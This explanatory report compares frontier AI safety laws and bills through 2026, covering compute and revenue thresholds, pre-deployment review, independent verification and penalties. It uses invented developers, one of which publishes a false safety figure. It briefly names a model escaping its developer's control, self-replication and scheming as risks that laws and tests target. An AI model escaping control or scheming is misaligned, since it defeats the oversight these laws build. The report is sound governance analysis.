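# Pre-deployment review, independent evaluation and revenue-based penalties for frontier AI developers

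## The instruments and the laws that propose them

Frontier AI laws and bills place safety duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers such models. Members of the US Congress had proposed several competing federal versions by early December 2026, but none had passed. Three tools appear repeatedly in these texts: a review of each model before release, an evaluation by someone independent of the developer, and a financial penalty for breaking the rules.

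### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so most US texts rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill of July 2026, the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has started to. Most laws add heavier duties once the company's revenue or spending passes a set level.

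These laws address catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: providing help, not available from public sources, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

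Small differences in wording change what counts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, left out the words "single incident". Thousands of small thefts totaling $1 billion could qualify under that draft but would not under the state laws. The EU definition is broader still. It includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

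### What each instrument does

Pre-deployment review examines a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release. Testers try to make the model do what they fear, such as breaking into a practice network or guiding a novice through a step in making a pathogen. They test it first with the safeguards off and then with them on. The review produces information about what the model can do without safeguards and how much of that a customer could reach with them on.

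Many of the laws connect the review to a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer states in advance which results would be too dangerous and later compares the model with that standard. Government staff can also test models. CSIS lists five companies (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) that had agreed by June 2026 to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examine their models before public release. An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework for such access.

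A developer's own staff have a conflict of interest when they review its models, because the company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. Independent evaluation gives some or all of the checking to people with no stake in the result, which makes the findings credible to outsiders. Such evaluations vary in depth, and the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives contains two kinds. One is a yearly compliance audit, in which an outside auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The other applies only to the very largest developers. Each must retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass the audit every year and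 still fail the IVO's assessment.

A civil penalty is a sum that a court or regulator orders a company to pay for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. Unlike damages, which compensate someone who has suffered harm, a penalty can apply even if nobody has been hurt, and a missing report may be enough. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty and can also ask the court for an injunction, an order to obey the law. A penalty gives the developer a financial reason to comply but does not itself take a model off the market. That requires a separate power, such as an emergency order, which lets the government temporarily suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

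### One release, from training to lawsuit

Corvane, an invented company, finishes training a model in February and plans to start selling it on May 1. In this example, the July text of the FRONTIER Act is in force, and Corvane is large enough to be subject to every duty in the Act.

Under the biology rule in its framework, Corvane will not release a model that, in more than two of ten trial sessions, gives a novice useful help with a pathogen beyond what public sources offer. The rule counts outside testers' sessions as well as the company's own. In March, Corvane's staff run ten sessions with safeguards off, and the model gives such help in seven. After they add a filter and train the model to refuse, the count falls to one. The tests have given Corvane's managers new information, and on these figures their own rule permits the release.

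In April the IVO repeats the sessions with testers who spend days looking for ways around the filter, and it counts four in ten. Corvane's figure was honest, but its testers had spent only hours looking. The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so Corvane cannot keep the bad result to itself. The IVO can recommend fixes but cannot stop the sale. If it concludes the risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

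Suppose the IVO does not find the risk imminent and Corvane goes ahead with the release on May 1. The Act requires a public transparency report before or at release. Corvane's report gives the figure of one in ten and says that outside testers agreed. This is a knowingly false statement, and the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The release itself is another violation, because the Act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and Corvane has broken its own two-in-ten rule.

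Nobody would have known about the seven-in-ten figure without the March sessions. If the IVO had not repeated those sessions, the public record would have remained at one in ten. The penalty matters last, when Corvane has the true figure and must decide whether to publish it.

The example assumes earlier disclosure than the text requires. An IVO decides how often to report, with at most six months between regular reports, so the four-in-ten result could have arrived well after the sale began. The transparency report may also appear on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. Penalties for knowing falsehoods are also limited, because a developer that runs no tests has no results to misstate. The duty to comply with the framework closes that gap only if the framework requires the tests. Much would therefore depend on the minimum contents for frameworks, which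 the July text leaves to a new Commerce Department official to set by regulation.

### Revenue as a threshold and revenue as the measure of a fine

Drafters use a company's revenue to decide whether a duty applies to it and how large a fine can be. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies the cost of compliance. Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

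SB 53 would cover both a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $1 billion and one with $50 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the law's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is 0.1 percent of the smaller company's revenue and 0.002 percent of the larger company's. Under the EU formula, the caps would be $30 million and $1.5 billion, or 3 percent of revenue in each case.

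A third developer, with revenue of $400 million, would fall below SB 53's threshold, so the law's main duties would not apply to it. The EU AI Act still could, because it covers models based on training compute or official designation and has no revenue test. The developer's maximum fine under the Act would be the fixed €15 million, since 3 percent of its revenue is only $12 million.

American bills that mention revenue do not necessarily base their fines on it. The three state laws and the Great American AI Act draft all combine a revenue threshold with fines in fixed dollar amounts. The July FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending, each totaled over three years, but the maximum daily fine for breaking the transparency rules is the same fixed dollar amount in every tier. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have based many of its fines on the cost of the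 computing power used to train the model. A legislature could use revenue for both purposes in one law, with a threshold to exempt small companies and a percentage to set the fine for the rest.

### The laws and bills

CSIS finds that all nine frameworks it compared require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. The frameworks differ on independent evaluation. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required an outside evaluator, but the versions the governors signed only require developers to disclose whether they used one. Illinois made outside audits compulsory in SB 315. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that legislators passed the bill in May 2026, and by October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*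 (2026) counted it among the enacted state laws.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

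Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The July version would preempt, or displace, state laws on frontier safety. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision leaves stronger state laws in place and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft of the bill followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

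Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas the other two rely on IVOs. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

| Law or bill | Date | Status in December 2026 | Main content |
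|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Duties for developers, computing providers and auditors, and a required ability to shut a model down |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | In force | Risk assessment and mitigation for the most capable general-purpose models, with fines as a share of turnover |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; outside evaluation optional |
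| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Signed; due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reporting and a dedicated state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Enacted | Close to SB 53 and RAISE, with compulsory third-party audits |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Discussion draft; its frontier provisions led to the FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs and a three-year bar on state laws about model development |
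| FRONTIER Act | July 2026, revised November 2026 | July bill pending in House committee; Trahan leads the revision | IVOs for the largest developers and emergency orders; only the July text preempts state laws |
| SAFE AI Act | November–December 2026 | Discussion draft | Government testing before internal or public use, and binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | New Senate bill; not passed | A license for each advanced model before release |

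Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapses with the session, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for a statute, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as effectively formalizing what the administration already does.

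## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law that requires reviews or audits must define which companies and models it covers. Drafters have four tests to choose from: the compute used to build a model, the developer's revenue, the developer's spending on AI, and the model's capabilities. Only the capabilities test concerns the danger directly, but lawmakers prefer the other three as proxies because companies already have those numbers.

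### Training compute

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the usual US threshold of 10^26. Another 2 trillion tokens would put it over that threshold. The same model would be at about nine times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. CSIS notes that EU officials can also designate models below their threshold.

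A developer has to reserve its chips before it starts training, so it can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply. The developer keeps logs, and its cloud provider knows how many chips the developer rented, but outsiders can only estimate the computing power used in training from clues such as the model's price and speed.

Compute has also become a weaker guide to capability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text, made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The FRONTIER Act counts compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but its definition does not mention compute used to produce training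 data. A company could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and use its outputs to train a smaller one with 4 × 10^25. The smaller model would not be a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, even if it had most of the larger one's skills.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports using compute but advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other metrics.

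### Revenue and AI spending

Revenue shows how easily a company could afford to comply. SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. California legislators raised the threshold from $100 million, a change the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists among those that answered opponents' concerns. The Great American AI Act draft also used $500 million.

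Auditors and tax authorities already check revenue, and listed companies publish it. But SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that launched its first product in February 2026 and earned $2 billion by December would not become a large frontier developer until January 2027. A company can also hold its revenue down by postponing sales.

A test based on revenue alone misses a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and use it only for its own research. With no revenue, it would be exempt from SB 53's main duties, including the duty to publish a safety framework.

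The July FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers by compute, revenue and AI spending. The lowest tier depends on compute alone and covers every frontier developer, each of which must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. The large tier, which adds the safety framework and yearly audit, applies when a developer and its affiliates have had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months. The very large tier, which adds the IVO, applies at revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period.

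The large tier's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, so even a laboratory with one modest product would pass it. But the bill requires both conditions, so a laboratory with no revenue stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. The policy framework Anthropic published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would avoid this by covering a developer of models above 10^25 operations that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

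Spending is harder for outsiders to check than revenue, because companies rarely publish it in the form needed to apply the law. The FRONTIER Act closes one loophole by counting spending whether a company records it as an immediate expense or as an investment spread over several years, but others remain. A company that uses the same chips to train models and to serve customers has to divide the cost between the two, and it could shrink its total by assigning more of the cost to serving customers. The definition also includes AI of every kind, so a carmaker's research on driver assistance would count toward the total if the carmaker also trained a frontier model.

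### Four developers compared

Corvane, the laboratory in the earlier example, would pass every test. The other three developers in the table are also invented. Tessaly is a start-up with investors but no revenue. Brandmere AI belongs to an industrial conglomerate. Qelva is a foreign company that lets anyone download its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The EU row assumes that each developer offers its model in the EU.

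| | Corvane | Tessaly | Brandmere AI | Qelva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Revenue, last calendar year | $8 billion | None | $20 million; $40 billion with parent | $200 million |
| Revenue, 36 months | $14 billion | None | $30 million; $115 billion with parent | $450 million |
| AI spending, last year | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $900 million | $600 million |
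| AI spending, 36 months | $22 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Very large tier | Lowest tier | Large tier | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered, through spending | Not covered | Not covered |

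Tessaly has trained a bigger model than Brandmere AI and spent more on AI, yet it has lighter duties under both American texts. Because Tessaly has no revenue, a fine set purely as a percentage of revenue would be zero.

Brandmere AI counts as large only if its parent's revenue is included, and the July bill as worded may not include it. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, through an intermediary, but does not mention direct control. Read literally, this means a parent that owns its laboratory outright is not an affiliate, and Brandmere AI would drop to the lowest tier. The drafters presumably meant to include both kinds of control, and a few added words would make that clear. Anthropic's test leaves Brandmere AI out because it counts only revenue from AI, and the group's AI spending is just under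 $1 billion a year.

Qelva has enough revenue and spending for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but the Act does not apply to it because its largest training run used fewer than 10^26 operations. A run that reached that threshold would formally bring Qelva under the Act, which covers companies operating in foreign commerce. American authorities would then have to collect any fine from a company that may have no assets in the United States, and they could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

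### Most Claude models fall below the US line

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, which puts them below the usual American threshold for coverage. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the lower compute use to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from each operation. Public estimates of the compute used for Claude had typically been too high.

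In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Kaplan now thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

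The word "most" allows exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. Commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement was consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26.

If any of Anthropic's training runs crossed the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its size would put it in the Act's top tier. Much of the Act still wouldn't apply to its smaller models, because the required safety framework, transparency reports and emergency orders cover only frontier models. A developer whose runs all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the Act, whatever its revenue and however capable its models.

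Anthropic has an interest in this debate, because it has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. That threshold would put more of its own models under regulation, so the request is not an obvious attempt to escape the rules. Some critics think stricter rules would help Anthropic by burdening its smaller competitors.

### A lower threshold, or one that can move

One of those critics, former Trump administration AI adviser David Sacks, wrote in an October 2026 post that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

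Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken that comparison, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models exceeded the proposed line by less than a factor of ten. The warning about start-ups depends on whether the bill includes a size test like the one in Anthropic's June framework. With that test, a start-up would have no duties until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research and development. Sacks's word "eventually" is a stronger point, since more companies will pass those amounts if the industry keeps expanding.

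Any fixed threshold will go out of date, and lawmakers have disagreed about who should be able to change it. California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Early drafts of SB 53 gave similar power to the Attorney General. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the Legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

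California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department to favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on compute meets the first two criteria, but mistaken public estimates of Claude's compute suggest that outsiders cannot verify it.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

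Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability had been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations at one review would take about 10^25 at the next, two years later. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the recent rate at 16 to 60 times a year for developers catching up with existing models. At 16 times a year, the same capability would take about 4 × 10^23 operations after two years. MIRI's estimate comes from a line fitted through the most efficient models and may be too high. But even the slower rate would leave the Act's threshold badly out of date by the second review.

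The argument for allowing only increases in the threshold is that an appointed official should not be able to extend a law to companies that Congress chose to leave out. Anthropic's framework recommends reviewing the criteria yearly, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overbroad discretion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule and applies only to later obligations. The same delay could also protect companies if the threshold were lowered.

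### Testing for capability

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a defended computer network. This would cover an efficient but dangerous model from a small company and exempt a large model with no dangerous skills. But a developer would have to train and test a model before knowing whether the law required testing. It could also avoid coverage by testing lightly, as Corvane's staff did without meaning to. Anthropic's June framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense over time but does not define one.

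The choice of measure also affects which models are covered. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace their work partly by pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). He had voluntary limits in mind, but Kaplan's objections, as 机器之心 reports them, would apply equally to a legal threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scores higher on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (149 against 137). A threshold set between the two losses would cover GPT-4.5 but not the stronger o3.

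Loss would also be easy to manipulate. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. It would have to weaken its product or misreport the results to look worse on the broader index.

A drafter could combine compute and capability thresholds by requiring a short capability test for models above a low compute threshold and reserving the most demanding duties for models that show dangerous capabilities. Developers would still know before training whether they had to run the test. The law would have to specify how much effort testers must make, because otherwise a weak test would be the easiest way to avoid those duties.

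### Covering the company instead of the model

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total spending includes this compute, but a count of operations for each model leaves out a good part of it.

A law could therefore cover any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI, and apply its duties to all of that company's most capable models. It would cover Tessaly, despite its lack of sales, and a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework are both narrower because they also require a compute threshold to be met. The law would need to define spending more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does, to exclude companies that spend their AI budgets on driverless cars or factory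 robots. It would still not cover an efficient laboratory that spent $300 million a year.

### Sparing small firms

The case for exempting small companies is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of their revenue. If a year of audits, lawyers and security staff costs $5 million, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a laboratory earning $10 billion and 25 percent for a start-up earning $20 million. Sacks argues that rich laboratories can absorb such costs more easily, which would give them an edge over smaller rivals. In July 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added SB 53's original $100 million revenue test for a similar reason, to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups.

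Opponents of these exemptions reply that the harm a model can do depends on its capabilities and on who can use it, not on the size of its developer. If a company with thirty employees released a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the public would face the same risk as if a large company had released it, and the small company would probably have fewer people working on safeguards. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling at close to the estimated rates, small companies will be able to afford to build models with today's dangerous capabilities within a few years.

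The biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, so rules for them give the earliest warning. That is a good reason to start with large companies, but not to exempt the rest permanently. It makes more sense to decide who has each duty by how much it costs. Reporting an incident or running a basic test for a dangerous skill costs far less than a yearly audit, so a small company can reasonably be asked to do both. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since every frontier developer must report serious incidents whatever its revenue. But its lowest tier begins at 10^26 operations, so a start-up that reached the same capability with a tenth of the compute would not have to report anything.

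## Reviewing a model before it is released

After defining which models it covers, a law must set out what happens to each one between the end of training and its release. Most proposals include the same steps: notice, access, testing, a written risk assessment, a decision, and a repeat of the review when the model changes. They differ on who carries out each step and whether a bad result can delay the release.

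### The steps of a review

A reviewer first needs notice that a model is coming. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the compute threshold, or after they learn that it will. Notice before training ends gives testers time to find staff and prepare.

The reviewer then needs access to the model. An ordinary customer account is enough to test the product as customers will get it. To test what the model can do without its filters and trained refusals, the reviewer needs a version that only the developer can supply. The developer will want its trade secrets protected, and the public also has an interest in keeping them secure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

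Safeguard test results depend on how hard the testers try, which is why Corvane's staff and its outside testers got such different counts. Readers learn very little from a report that omits the hours, tools and number of attempts.

The number of sessions also matters. Under Corvane's two-in-ten rule, a model that gives dangerous help 40 percent of the time would still pass about one time in six by luck. If the rule instead allowed dangerous help in up to 20 of 100 sessions, the same model would almost never pass. A law that requires testing without setting a minimum number of sessions lets a developer choose the smaller sample.

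Someone must then write down what the test results mean for the public. This requires estimates that the tests do not provide, such as how many people would attempt an attack and what they would need besides the model. Finally, either the developer or an official decides whether to release the model.

A review can go out of date within weeks if the developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools or loosens a filter. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but a drafter has to decide what counts as substantial. The threshold should be high enough that bug fixes don't require retesting, but low enough to cover an update that adds a dangerous skill. One workable rule would require a short set of screening tests for each update and a full review only if the scores rise by more than a set amount.

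### From a published report to a license

SB 53 constrains developers the least. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether to release the model. It must publish a transparency report before or at release, but no official has to read the report before the model is released. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how much it used outside evaluators.

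In addition to disclosure, the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardized methods, try to provoke dangerous behavior, and assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55). Developers can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to help show compliance. Those who sign also commit to sending the Commission's AI Office a report, normally before the model goes on the market, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They do not have to wait for the Office to agree, but the Commission can later run its own evaluation or impose a fine.

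In June 2026, OpenAI proposed going further with a mandatory government test, in a framework called "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". Khan (2026) examined the framework clause by clause in a paper of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by statute, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

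Khan concludes that this would amount to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule. That may understate the pressure on a developer that ignores a published warning, since customers would see the warning and a court could use it as evidence after an accident. But if the deadline passes before the team has findings, there is nothing to publish. Liability also comes too late for the worst cases, because a lawsuit cannot undo an attack with a pathogen.

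Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter program in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would place it in the Department of Energy, which has long experience with nuclear secrets. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a requirement that developers submit models above a compute threshold for government testing before releasing them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a stronger rule that bars deployment until a system meets the bill's safety criteria. The difference matters because a developer can meet a requirement to submit a model even if the model does badly in testing.

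The stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is mainly to gather evidence. The program would give legislators test data and lessons on which to base later regulation. The department would then send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, based on tests for behavior such as self-replication, scheming and automated AI development. This approach has an advantage over immediate licensing because officials would learn what the tests can measure before writing pass marks into law.

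Under the SAFE AI Act, the government testers inside each company would check a model against government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testers who work on site can follow a model through training rather than learning about it in a few weeks at the end. They may also grow close to the company's staff, so it would be important to rotate them and limit their later employment with the company.

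Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or what resources go into development, and require a stated level of human oversight. They read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. During the Act's 18-month delay, a developer that releases a model every two months would release nine models.

The strictest design requires approval before release, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act does. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring them.

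An earlier proposal, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, was a 2024 Senate bill that would also have required approval. Its sponsors asked Congress to address extreme risks while keeping the American industry ahead of foreign adversaries and leaving room for new companies. Critics of licensing still raise concerns about foreign competition and new companies.

| Design | Who examines the model | Condition for release | Effect of a bad result |
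|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Publish a transparency report | The developer decides, within its own framework |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer; the Commission can also test | Assess and reduce risks; signatories also report to the AI Office | Release can go ahead; the Commission can act later |
| OpenAI's framework | CAISI | Complete the test or wait for the deadline | Published findings, but no block |
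| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Take part in the program; by Nextgov's account, also meet its criteria | No deployment, on Nextgov's account |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside the company | Meet government standards | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private evaluators | Obtain a license | No release without approval |

Only the first two designs are law. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed by June 2026, while milder ones that resembled existing industry practice had passed.

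### Licensing and the comparison with drugs

Supporters of licensing often compare it with drug approval. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The company pays for the trials, and FDA staff examine the data. If the agency runs late, the drug stays off the market.

Under a 1938 American law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, a model could go on sale if CAISI missed its deadline. In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each finding restarted the 60 days. During the delay, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that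 the FDA had to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

Kelsey's case is usually told as an argument for requiring approval. It also suggests a better kind of deadline, one that starts running only when the developer has supplied everything the testers need. A developer would then gain nothing by withholding the unfiltered version of its model and waiting for the deadline to pass.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The FDA approves a fixed substance for stated uses, whereas a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses and its developer may change it every few weeks. Drug trials can measure side effects in patients who resemble later patients, but no trial can measure how often terrorists using a model will succeed. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new molecule within ten months of accepting the file, and a developer on a two-month cycle would finish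 five more models in that time.

The case for approval is in one respect stronger for AI models than for drugs. Most of a drug's harm falls on the people who take it, and they can weigh the risk with a doctor. But the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model involved, so warning its customers would not protect them.

A license also needs a test that a model can pass or fail. Khan points out that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Methods for testing hacking and weapons skills are also unsettled, but they are more developed. A licensing law could start with those skills and add the other risks when usable tests exist. If it required proof of safety for all of these risks from the start, officials would have to refuse every model or approve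 some on guesswork.

### How US government review worked in 2026

In 2026, no federal statute required developers to submit models for review. The review process was based on an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. Trump had planned to sign a version on May 21 but held off because the order might hurt US competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

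*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order sets no separate waiting period before public release.

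Because the benchmark concerns hacking, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might not qualify. Testing for biological risks would then depend on CAISI's separate testing agreements. The Congressional Research Service lists three further gaps: major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

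The administration completed a framework to carry out the order by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to go over a draft that week, according to *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported after the meeting that the plan exempted lower-cost open models. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).
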